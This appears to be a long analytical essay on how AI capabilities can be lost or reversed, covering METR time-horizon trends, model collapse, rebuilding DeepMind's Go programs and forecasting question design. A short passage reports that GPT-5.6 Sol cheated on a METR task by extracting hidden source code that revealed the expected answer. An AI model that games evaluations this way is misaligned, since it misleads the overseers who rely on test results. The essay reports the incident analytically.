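Waymo began offering driverless highway rides in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. It paused them in several US markets in May 2026 because of problems in construction zones, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. In June it recalled 3,871 driving systems because their software might let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway, according to the notice from NHTSA (2026), the US road safety agency.

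The problem returned in November. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, after several entered a construction closure, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported that the cars were still carrying passengers on city streets a week later.

This case combines two kinds of reversal. Passengers lost a service that usually worked, and Waymo had to correct its belief that the cars were ready for freeways. The cars probably hadn't become worse at driving. Construction closures are a small part of freeway driving, but a car that handles them badly can't safely drive without restrictions on where it goes.

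### Open weights

A developer can stop distributing an open-weight model, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on June 9, thousands of people might have had copies by the time the order arrived. Those copies would have protected users from a sudden withdrawal, but they would also have prevented Anthropic or the government from taking the model back if it had proved dangerous.

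Dong and colleagues point out that nobody can deprecate or remotely alter weights that a researcher runs locally. They found 22,883 papers that used open-weight language models. Among the uses where they could identify the model's size, the median was 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a good home computer. Many researchers can't afford the hardware to run the largest open models, so they rely on hosting services and can lose access when a service withdraws a model.

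Hosting companies retire open models too. The study with the 293 saved outputs lost access to four models, including the version of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights. The researchers write that neither they nor a reviewer can query it any longer, but this applies only to the hosted service they used, and anyone with a downloaded copy can still run it. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, deactivates models at the end of a published schedule, after which requests return an error.

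Software can also stop working with old weights. Running the weights requires a program that implements the network's design and turns text into tokens. Developers update such programs mainly for current models, and an old version may depend on other software that no longer installs. A researcher can reduce this risk by archiving the program, tokenizer and settings along with the weights. If the network's design is public, a programmer can also write a new program to run it and check the program by comparing its outputs with saved ones.

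Hardware support lasts longer than most hosted models, but it also ends. Nvidia's CUDA software, which many AI programs use to run on the company's processors, dropped support for the V100 processor in version 13, released in 2025. V100s still work with older versions of CUDA, and newer processors can usually run the same weights. An old open model is therefore inconvenient to maintain, but far easier to recover than a closed model whose owner has switched it off.

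## Can the means of building an AI system be lost?

If every copy of a model's weights disappeared, its developer would have to train the model again. That would take training data, training code, processors, money, and people who know how to make a large training run work.

Retraining would not reproduce a model exactly, because training involves random choices, but most users only need a system that does the job as well as the old one. So an ability disappears completely only if no working copy of the model remains and nobody can build another that performs as well.

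### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the "technological completion conjecture" in *The Future of Humanity*. He suggests that if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

Bostrom argues that a capability can usually be reached by more than one route. Even if nobody works on a particular route, general progress in instruments and understanding may make it so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He says the conjecture could be false if a capability is physically possible but too difficult to develop even with endless effort, or if people never develop a capability that they could. He also accepts that some regions have stagnated or regressed for long periods.

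The conjecture is compatible with long reversals, because if an ability vanished for fifty years and then returned, people would still have obtained it. It concerns basic capabilities, such as playing Go better than any human, rather than particular systems such as AlphaGo.

### Uninventing the atomic bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that a technology can be partly "uninvented". Their argument has three premises:

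- Designing a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge, which is skill that people can't fully write down, like the skill of riding a bicycle.
- People learn such skills from one another or by long trial and error, and lose them without practice.
- If design stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the last skilled designers would die without successors.

Anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent much of the technology, even with the old documents in hand.

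Some of the evidence comes from the history of the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, as MacKenzie (1996) recounts in *Knowing Machines*. The staff grew partly because of a decision to purify plutonium there, but also because many engineering tasks turned out to be much harder than the physicists had expected.

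According to Mackenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Soviet designers had a detailed description of the American bomb from a spy but still took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Missing design skill explains only some of the delay, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war.

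The two researchers interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. Designers insisted that their work still required human judgment despite computer simulations, and some feared that a ban on testing would let bad judgment go unnoticed. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. During a pause in testing that began in 1958, staff came to trust their calculations more as senior colleagues left. A later test showed that they had badly underestimated how aging affected the weapons.

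MacKenzie concedes that reinvention would be easier than invention. People would know it was possible, could learn related skills in civilian industries, and might need less expertise to build a crude weapon than a sophisticated one.

Later evidence is mixed. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an experiment in which the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a design, but experienced designers had worked out the results of any tests the physicists proposed, and nobody built the bomb.

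American laboratories have also trained new designers without full nuclear tests, using supercomputers and smaller experiments, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. The laboratories' managers still say that the weapons' reliability depends on expert judgment. The skill therefore seems real, but an institution can preserve it by paying people to keep practicing. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons program, along with the loss of its materials and institutions.

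### Lisp machines

AI researchers have already abandoned one technology, the Lisp machine. In the 1980s, companies such as Symbolics sold these computers, which were designed to run Lisp, then the main programming language of American AI research. Their processors checked the type of data each operation was handling, which ordinary computers did slowly. Many customers used the machines to build expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from human specialists.

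The market for Lisp machines began to collapse in 1987 as cheaper general-purpose computers became fast enough to run Lisp well. Expert systems also disappointed many customers, partly because someone had to keep updating their rules. Most companies that sold tools for building expert systems closed, shrank or moved into other software.

Nobody manufactures Lisp machines now, and few people have designed one. Programmers also lost a system that let them inspect and change almost any part of the computer's software while it ran. Expert systems went out of date when their owners stopped maintaining them, and some of the specialist knowledge in them had never been recorded anywhere else.

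Other software absorbed much of the rest. Automatic memory management, which began with Lisp, is now standard in languages such as Python and Java, and businesses still use rule-based programs to check applications and set prices. Modern computers also run Lisp far faster than Lisp machines did.

A specialized craft decayed once nobody paid for it, as MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect, but the basic capability survived by other means, which fits Bostrom's argument. People gave up Lisp machines because they had something cheaper, so we can't infer from this case what would happen if they lost a technology they still needed.

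### Rebuilding AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind's Go programs are a better test, because outsiders wanted them and couldn't get them. The company described its methods in papers but did not release the code or weights.

The original AlphaGo learned partly from hundreds of thousands of games by strong players. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019) reports that outsiders had trouble getting that much data and that their attempts to copy the program failed. In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from games against itself, so anyone with enough computing power could now generate the data.

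The amount looked impossible. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Go programmer, measured how fast his own graphics processor could run a network like AlphaGo Zero's. It would need 9.3 seconds per move, so 29 million games of about 200 moves would take

29,000,000 × 200 × 9.3 seconds ≈ 1,700 years

Pascutto asked other programmers whether he had missed a factor of 100. David (2017), in *Zero performance*, replied that the network might be twice as large as necessary, and that half the training would be enough for professional strength. Pascutto proposed sharing the work among volunteers, but he expected at most 80, and with that many it would still have taken about 20 years.

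The project he started, Leela Zero, took more than a year to reach the top level, according to Jane Street's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019). Others had more hardware or better methods. The table uses figures from that paper and, for the 2020 run, from KataGo's developers. A processor-year is one processor running for a year. Google's TPUs are not directly comparable with graphics processors.

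| Program | Processors | Training time | Processor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (DeepMind, 2017) | 5,000 TPUs | Several days | 41 |
| ELF OpenGo (Facebook) | 2,000 graphics processors | 13 to 14 days | 74 |
| KataGo, 2019 run | About 27 graphics processors | 19 days | 1.4 |
| KataGo, 2020 run, to pass the 2019 run | 28 graphics processors | 12 to 14 days | About 1 |

KataGo's 2019 network was stronger than ELF OpenGo's, although its training had used only about a fiftieth as much computing.

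The people who rebuilt these systems still had to fill gaps in the papers. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) found in *ELF OpenGo* that DeepMind had not specified two search settings or, for AlphaZero, how many past games to keep for training. They chose their own values and studied how some of these choices affected the program.

The ELF OpenGo team lost the means of building one of its own systems. The version that beat top professionals was a prototype from April 2018. The team had changed the code during training, so nobody could train the same model again. But the prototype's weights survived, and the team's next training run produced a network about 150 Elo points stronger.

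Work on chess went more quickly. Volunteers released Leela Chess Zero in late 2017, and it beat its first grandmaster in April 2018. Tanksley and Wunsch report that it won a cup for chess programs in February 2019. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists further projects built on DeepMind's method, including PhoenixGo, from the Chinese company Tencent, and Polygames, which covers games such as Hex and Othello.

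The people who rebuilt DeepMind's Go system had unusual advantages. DeepMind had published the main ideas and shown that they worked, self-play supplied the data, and the rules of the game determined who had won. Developers of today's leading language models publish much less, and no simple rule can score most of what the models write. The Go projects show that a system can be rebuilt without its weights or complete instructions, but they are weak evidence about whether one could be rebuilt if its methods and data were both secret.

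### Why rebuilding gets cheaper

KataGo needed less computing because Wu improved the training method. For example, the program searched most moves quickly and only some deeply, so it could finish more games with the same amount of computing. It also learned to predict who would own each point on the board, which gave the network feedback on where it had gone wrong as well as whether it had lost. Some of these ideas apply only to Go, but others could help elsewhere.

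Researchers see a similar trend in language models. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If *C*₀ is the computing a system needs today and *h* is the halving time, an equal system will need

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

after time *t*. With *h* at eight months, the requirement falls to 1/64 in four years. The estimate is uncertain, and its range of 5 to 14 months for *h* gives anything from about 1/780 to 1/11. It also measures how well models predict text, so other skills may follow a different trend.

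Cheaper processors reduce the cost further. Later developers also avoid some of the failed experiments that the first one paid for, and they can often start from free software or an open-weight model. Many companies may therefore be able to afford to build an ability that only one could afford a few years earlier.

### What could break the pattern

A chip shortage could limit the ability to build AI systems. A few factories make the most advanced AI processors, and running one takes considerable skill that outsiders would struggle to copy. If a war or disaster closed these factories, training new models would become harder, but people could still use existing models because the processors already made would keep working for years.

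Suppose the shortage cut a developer's computing by 90%. If the computing needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, the developer could repeat its earlier result after log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months. The real delay would probably be longer, because researchers also need computing to find better methods.

Developers could also lose access to data, the lack of which stopped outsiders from copying the first AlphaGo. Websites can block the programs that collect their text, and owners can refuse to license it. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that developers will exhaust high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Running out of new text would limit growth but wouldn't stop developers from rebuilding a system, since the old text would still exist. A newcomer without permission to use that text would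 be worse off than a company that already had a copy.

Skill is the hardest of these to assess. If only a few firms know how to train the largest models, their failure or a long halt in training could destroy knowledge that isn't in any paper. MacKenzie and Spinardi's first premise seems at least partly true of AI, since even the ELF OpenGo team could not repeat one of its own training runs. The premise about a long break in practice doesn't currently hold, because companies train models all the time and employees take their skills with them when they change jobs. AI developers can also rerun saved code and test the result, whereas weapons designers under a test ban can't test their designs by setting off a bomb.

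### Model collapse

Training data could also get worse while remaining available. As AI-written text spreads across the web, future models will train on more of it. This could lead to model collapse, a decline in quality that can occur when each generation of models learns from the output of earlier ones.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, demonstrated model collapse with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first trained it further on Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. The model then generated a dataset of the same size to train the next generation, which did the same for the one after it. Later generations predicted the real articles less well and made strange errors. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth generation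 wrote about something "translated into more than 100" languages.

Rare material tends to disappear first. If a kind of sentence makes up a share *q* of a model's output, the chance that it is completely absent from *M* sentences is

(1 − *q*)^*M*

If a kind of sentence occurs once in 10,000 sentences, a sample of 10,000 will contain none about 37% of the time. A successor that learns only from a sample missing that kind of sentence has no examples of it.

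This experiment discarded all the original data after the first generation. When the researchers kept a random 10% of it in each round, performance fell only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) responded to an earlier version of this work in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, arguing that developers usually add new data to old data instead of replacing it. They trained sequences of language models with 9 million to 125 million weights, using a collection of simple children's stories. Errors grew when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to it.

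The larger dataset was not enough to explain the difference. Models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers used equally large datasets that were entirely synthetic. A simplified mathematical model gives the same pattern. Here the first model's error counts as 1:

| Treatment of data | Error after *n* generations | After 10 |
|---|---|---|
| New output replaces old data | *n* | 10 |
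| New output replaces old data, and the dataset grows | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* | 2.9 |
| New output joins old data | At most 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/*n*² | At most 1.55 |

The last sum never exceeds about 1.65, however many generations follow.

Even when the original data was kept, errors rose slowly in a test with photographs of faces, and details such as glasses disappeared. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the language test, so that test shows the value of keeping the original data but is little evidence of whether people must have written it.

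### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later research supports the remedy but finds limits. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse to a gradual loss of information about the real data, which developers can counter by keeping old data or adding new real data. But *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating too much synthetic data can produce a worse model than using real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that training data that is only 0.1% synthetic can stop a model from improving.

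That proof is compatible with the result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues because the two concern different outcomes. A model's errors can stay within a limit over many generations even when more data no longer reduces them. *Position* (2025), a critique of the field, counts eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict, and argues that people have turned a complicated question into an oversimplified threat.

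The early experiments did not cover models that learn from many other models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes networks of models that train on one another's output. A model collapses if a chain of training data connects it to a source that has no stable data of its own. A model that learns only from synthetic text can avoid collapse if the text comes from a stable source. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) finds that a variety of models also helps.

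Contamination of the web with AI text is increasing. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites an estimate that AI text became about four times as common in top search results between 2023 and 2025, and a projection that up to 74% of newly indexed pages may contain some. New models kept improving over the same years. This shows that developers have been able to work around the contamination, but it doesn't prove that the contamination is harmless, because developers can filter their data.

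Even after a severe collapse, a company could keep selling its old model, so the greater risk is to anyone who has to start again. A company with an archive of text from before chatbots became common could train on that, but a newcomer collecting text today would have to separate human writing from AI writing or pay for access to such an archive.

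## What do reversals mean for forecasts of AI progress?

Forecasters usually extend past trends. One of the trends they use most is the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI can handle, and it has risen steeply through the faults and withdrawals described so far. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. A reversal matters to such a forecast only if it is large compared with that growth, or if it affects something the trend doesn't measure.

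### Time horizons

Kinniment and colleagues work at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a skilled person. METR pays experts to attempt its tasks, times the successful attempts, and then has each AI system try every task about six times. It fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p*(*t*) is the system's predicted chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The constant *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system is predicted to succeed half the time. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the system should complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

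A model's time horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI spends on it. It also averages over very uneven results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate they grow about 3.3-fold a year, compared with about tenfold at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

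The same multiple of the horizon can reflect different gains in ability, however. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and a model whose horizon fell from 15 minutes to 4 would have lost little ability.

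### Have any new releases scored lower?

In January 2026 METR published horizons for 12 models, and no newer model from OpenAI or Anthropic scored below the one it replaced. An apparent exception came in February. On the personal blog *AGI Progress Journal*, akimakimov (2026) reports METR's figures of 394 minutes for GPT-5.2 and 390 for the newer GPT-5.3-Codex, and calls the difference a significant regression.

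A difference of four minutes is far too small to support that. METR's 95% interval for a model of similar strength, Claude Opus 4.5, ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a standard error of about half a doubling. GPT-5.3-Codex came out 56 days after GPT-5.2, and the current trend implies an improvement of half a doubling in that time. Even with that improvement, it would have scored below GPT-5.2 about one time in four if the two errors were independent. METR gives both models the same tasks, so their errors partly cancel and the true chance is lower. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex, and METR estimated its horizon at 870 minutes, so the best available horizon more than doubled while OpenAI's stayed level.

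METR's estimates for unchanged models have moved much more than this. In January METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and replaced its testing software. These are some of the horizons before and after, in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
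| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Comparing scores across the old and new task sets could produce a false reversal. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 173 minutes on the old tasks, which looks like a fall from GPT-5's 214 minutes on the new ones, but GPT-5 had scored only 138 minutes on the old tasks.

METR also lowered its record horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 after correcting a mistake in its curve fitting in March. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the new estimate as about 12 hours, down from 14.5.

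Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On software alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A programmer who switched from Fable 5.1 to GPT-6 Astra might have got worse results, but the best available software score did not fall, because Fable 5.1 was still on sale.

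The clearest drop in the AI capability available to the public was the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 from June 12 to July 1, 2026. METR's chart can't show this withdrawal because it plots each model once, at its release date. METR also warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. In mid-2026 the list had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, the model whose long-document score had dropped sharply. Retirements also limit the data. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models in January, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

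### Why record charts hide declines

A chart of records leaves out every model that was worse than its predecessor. Of the 33 models that METR measured on its old tasks, only 17 set a record when they came out.

Picking the top score also favors lucky models. Suppose ten models are equally good, with a true score of 70, and the test has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. Some models will score above 70 and some below, and the chart will show only the highest. To see how far above 70 that is likely to be, let Φ(*z*) be the probability that one model's error is less than *z* standard deviations. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that all ten are below *z* is

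Φ(*z*)^10

This equals one half when Φ(*z*) is 0.5^(1/10) = 0.933, which happens at *z* = 1.5. So half the time the top score is more than 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 points too high. The average is slightly larger because the luckiest results can be very lucky:

average excess = 1.54 × 3 ≈ 4.6 points

The chart would show about 74.6 for a group of models whose true score is 70.

The same effect can create false progress. If developers released these ten models one after another, the record would start at 70 on average and climb to 74.6, although no model was better than the first. After 100 such models, the record would reach about 77.5. The effect can also create false reversals. If someone retested the record-holder among the ten, its score would fall by 4.6 points on average, and an equally good successor would also score 4.6 points below the record on average.

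The bias is smaller when models really differ, because the winner then owes more of its lead to ability. If true scores also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation *s*, and the error has standard deviation *e*, the top score of ten is too high by an average of

1.54 × *e*² / √(*s*² + *e*²)

With *e* = 3 and *s* = 6, that is about 2.1 points.

If ten equally good models were each measured with a standard error of half a doubling, the highest result on METR's chart would be too high by about 0.8 doublings, or three months of progress at the current rate. The real excess is probably smaller, because the models are tested on the same tasks and are not equally good. Growth from one hour to 27 is nearly five doublings, so lucky measurements can't explain most of it. A constant excess would raise the whole line without making it steeper. Theuptick in slope would require the excess to grow,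 for example because more companies released models or the measurements became noisier.

The measurements have become noisier. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of its tasks were hard enough to test the model. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that take a person eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. *How to game the METR plot* made a similar complaint about 2025, when the leading models had horizons between one and four hours and only 14 tasks fell in that range.

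The growth rate has held up in at least one test. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and for people's failed attempts. Individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon together, so it doesn't change the slope. METR may, however, have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, and this possible bias, which could change the slope, remains untested.

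A forecaster who wants to know what people will be able to use could also plot the available frontier and the score of each company's default model.

### The cost of losing the newest model

Suppose a group loses access to the newest model and has to use one that is *m* months older. If both models lie on the trend and the doubling time is *d* months, the share of the time horizon that remains is

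2^(−*m*/*d*)

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model six months older would have 2^(−1.67), or about 31%, of the newer model's horizon. Going back to the older model would reduce a horizon of 27 hours to about 8.5 hours.

| Age of the fallback model | Share left, doubling every 3.6 months | Share left, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 82% | 91% |
| 3 months | 56% | 74% |
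| 6 months | 31% | 55% |
| 12 months | 10% | 30% |

Faster progress makes the same delay a bigger setback, since an older model is further behind. With β = 1, losing 69% of the horizon cuts the odds of success on any task by a factor of 3.2, but the share of work lost depends on how reliably the newer model did the task. The success rate would fall from 50% to 24% on one task, from 90% to 74% on an easier one, and from 99% to only 97% on one easier still, so people who mainly give AI short, easy tasks might barely notice.

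The formula uses age as a stand-in for ability, so it fails for models off the trend. Users who lost Fable 5 in June could fall back on Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the month before. Going back one month on the trend would have shortened their horizon by 18%. The real loss could have been much larger on the hardest work, because Fable 5 belonged to a more capable class of model.

On a logarithmic chart, a loss of this kind lowers the group's line by *m*/*d* doublings. The line then continues at its old slope, as long as new models keep arriving and the group can use them with the same delay. If the newest model becomes available again, the line returns to where it would have been. If it doesn't, the group regains its old horizon once it gets a model equal to the one it lost, which takes about six months in this example.

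The slope could change if developers lost a model they were using to build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. If losing its best model halved a developer's rate of progress for six months, it would end that period three months behind. Its growth rate would recover when the model returned, but its horizon would still be 56% of what it would otherwise have been. This is speculative, because a developer barred from selling a model can often keep using it internally.

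### Higher reliability

A model that fails half the time is useful only if someone can check its work easily. METR therefore also reports an 80% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes (tdo 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), and its 50% horizon was about 5.5 times longer.

The 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, so the 80% horizon reaches any given task length a roughly fixed time after the 50% horizon does. The 50% horizon is four to six times as long, a gap of 2 to 2.6 doublings, or seven to nine months at the current pace.

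Higher thresholds are much harder to estimate. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. Forecasters have to extrapolate, and the answer depends on the curve they assume. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a system has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. The chance of finishing a task is then 2^(−*t*/*h*), so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The horizon for a required success rate *r* is

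ln(*r*) / ln(0.5) × *h*

That makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR's curve with β = 1 gives a quarter, a ninth and a ninety-ninth. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, 99% reliability at a given task length arrives about two years after 50% reliability by either method.

Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's usual curve can't establish this, because tasks that each have a constant failure rate could produce the same curve if some are harder than others. Zhao also reports Jonas Moss's finding that allowing for such differences changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. An estimate of when AI will be 99% reliable is therefore much less certain than METR's main trend.

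Repeated success is another demanding standard. In an analysis that Zhao cites, a model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, was about 2.4 times shorter when success meant completing the task four times out of four.

Exploits and other blind spots do the most damage at high thresholds. Suppose a share *q* of tasks of every length contains a trap that always makes the system fail, and the system otherwise follows METR's curve with β = 1. To succeed on a share *r* of all tasks, it has to do better on the tasks without traps, which means keeping to shorter ones. The share of its horizon that remains is

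1 − *q* / (1 − *r*)

The denominator is the share of failures that the user will tolerate, and the traps use up *q* of it. The table shows a system with a 50% horizon of 27 hours before and after someone adds traps to 5% of its tasks:

| Required success rate | Horizon without traps | Horizon with traps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 24.3 hours |
| 80% | 6.8 hours | 5.1 hours |
| 90% | 3 hours | 1.5 hours |
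| 95% | 1.4 hours | None |
| 99% | 16 minutes | None |

The 50% horizon would fall by only a tenth, too little for METR to distinguish from noise, but the system could no longer reach 95% reliability at any task length.

An opponent can also increase *q*. Large rings are rare in ordinary Go, but the program trained to exploit KataGo made them in nearly every game and usually won. KataGo can't meet even a 50% threshold against an opponent like that.

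### Writing questions that a reversal can't confuse

Forecasters often bet on yes-or-no questions, such as "Will AI beat the best human at Go?" That question would still resolve yes after the exploits, because AlphaGo did beat Lee Sedol and Ke Jie. Kellin Pelrine's victories don't change the answer, since he is a strong amateur and not the best human.

Other wordings give different answers. "Can any human beat the best Go programs?" resolves yes because Pelrine has done it. "Will a top professional win an official match against a leading program in 2026?" resolves yes if handicap games count, because Shin Jin-seo won with two extra stones, and probably no if they don't. Once a question about whether something has happened resolves yes, it stays yes, but the answer to whether AI can still do something can change from one date to the next.

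A better version would name the opponent, the conditions, who has access to the program and how long the result has to last:

> Will a fixed version of a Go program win at least 16 of 20 games against a player ranked in the world's top five, in a match ending by December 31, 2027, and do so again in a second match against the same player six months later? The games use a full-sized board, 7.5 points of komi and no handicap stones. The program runs on one named computer and has 30 seconds per move, while the player has three hours per game. For three months before each match, the player may study the program with any computer help and learn any published exploit, but must play unaided. Anyone must be able to download the program from the start of the first match to the end of the second.

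If the two sides were equally strong, the program would win 16 or more games only 0.6% of the time, so luck is unlikely to decide a match. The second match tests whether the program's advantage lasts once people have had time to look for weaknesses. Under the download rule, a company can't win the match and then withdraw the program. Allowing exploits makes the outcome much harder to predict, because no published test shows how the 2026 versions of KataGo perform against a newly trained attack. A question about ordinary play alone should explicitly ban known exploits.

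Forecasting questions about benchmarks should also name the harness, and the spending limit if there is one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. With the neutral harness that ARC Prize applies to every company's models, the model scored 62.7%, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The question "Will a model score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 this year?" could therefore resolve either way.

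A forecasting question about time horizons should specify the task set and how to score runs in which the model cheats. METR's (2026) result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored such runs. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR could count runs like this as failures, count them as successes, or leave them out.

Cotra's forecasts show why the task set matters. In January 2026, her median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, she thought that was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is close to her first guess, but it comes from newer and harder tasks. It doesn't show what the same models would have scored on the old tasks, so we can't use it to tell which forecast was better.

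### When reversals are only noise

Many forecasters would reply that all these reversals are noise on a very fast trend. One way to test this is to convert each setback into the time that the trend needs to make up for it. If a horizon shrinks by a factor of *f*, that takes 3.6 × log₂(*f*) months:

| Setback | Factor | Time to make it up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex scoring below GPT-5.2 | 1.01 | 2 days |
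| Correction to Opus 4.6's horizon | 1.2 | 1 month |
| Largest error ErnestScribbler considered | 2.3 | 4 months |
| Largest downward re-estimate in January 2026 | 2.4 | 4 months |
| Falling back to a model six months older | 3.2 | 6 months |

All of these are small compared with the tenfold growth expected in a year. The objection is right for forecasts of the best AI system anyone will have a year or more from now, on ordinary tasks and at 50% reliability. A forecaster who had treated the tiny drop in February 2026 as the start of a plateau would have been badly wrong. The objection is also right about brief losses of access. During the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable, the trend would have added only about 13% to the best horizon.

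Average growth is the wrong basis for forecasts that depend on a particular date, user or task. A company with a deadline in June 2026 could not use the average for the year. A customer who needed Opus 4.6's skill at finding passages in long documents gained nothing from better coding scores. Growth in the 50% horizon also does little to predict when a system will stop losing to an opponent who looks for its weaknesses. KataGo became far stronger at ordinary Go over several years before anyone discovered the ring exploit.

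The objection also assumes that developers keep releasing better models. If they stopped, because they lacked chips or a government ordered them to, the best available model would get worse each time a provider retired the leader.

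## Which safety claims depend on an ability lasting, or staying absent?

A forecaster who overlooks a reversal can correct the forecast later, but a company that relies on an ability for safety may discover its mistake only after someone has been harmed. Some developers explain why they think a system is safe in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting.

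The claim that a medical chatbot rarely gives dangerous advice might rest on a test in which doctors found 2 dangerous answers in a sample of 1,000. This evidence supports the claim only if three assumptions hold: the sampled questions resemble what patients ask, the doctors can recognize bad advice, and patients use the same chatbot the doctors tested.

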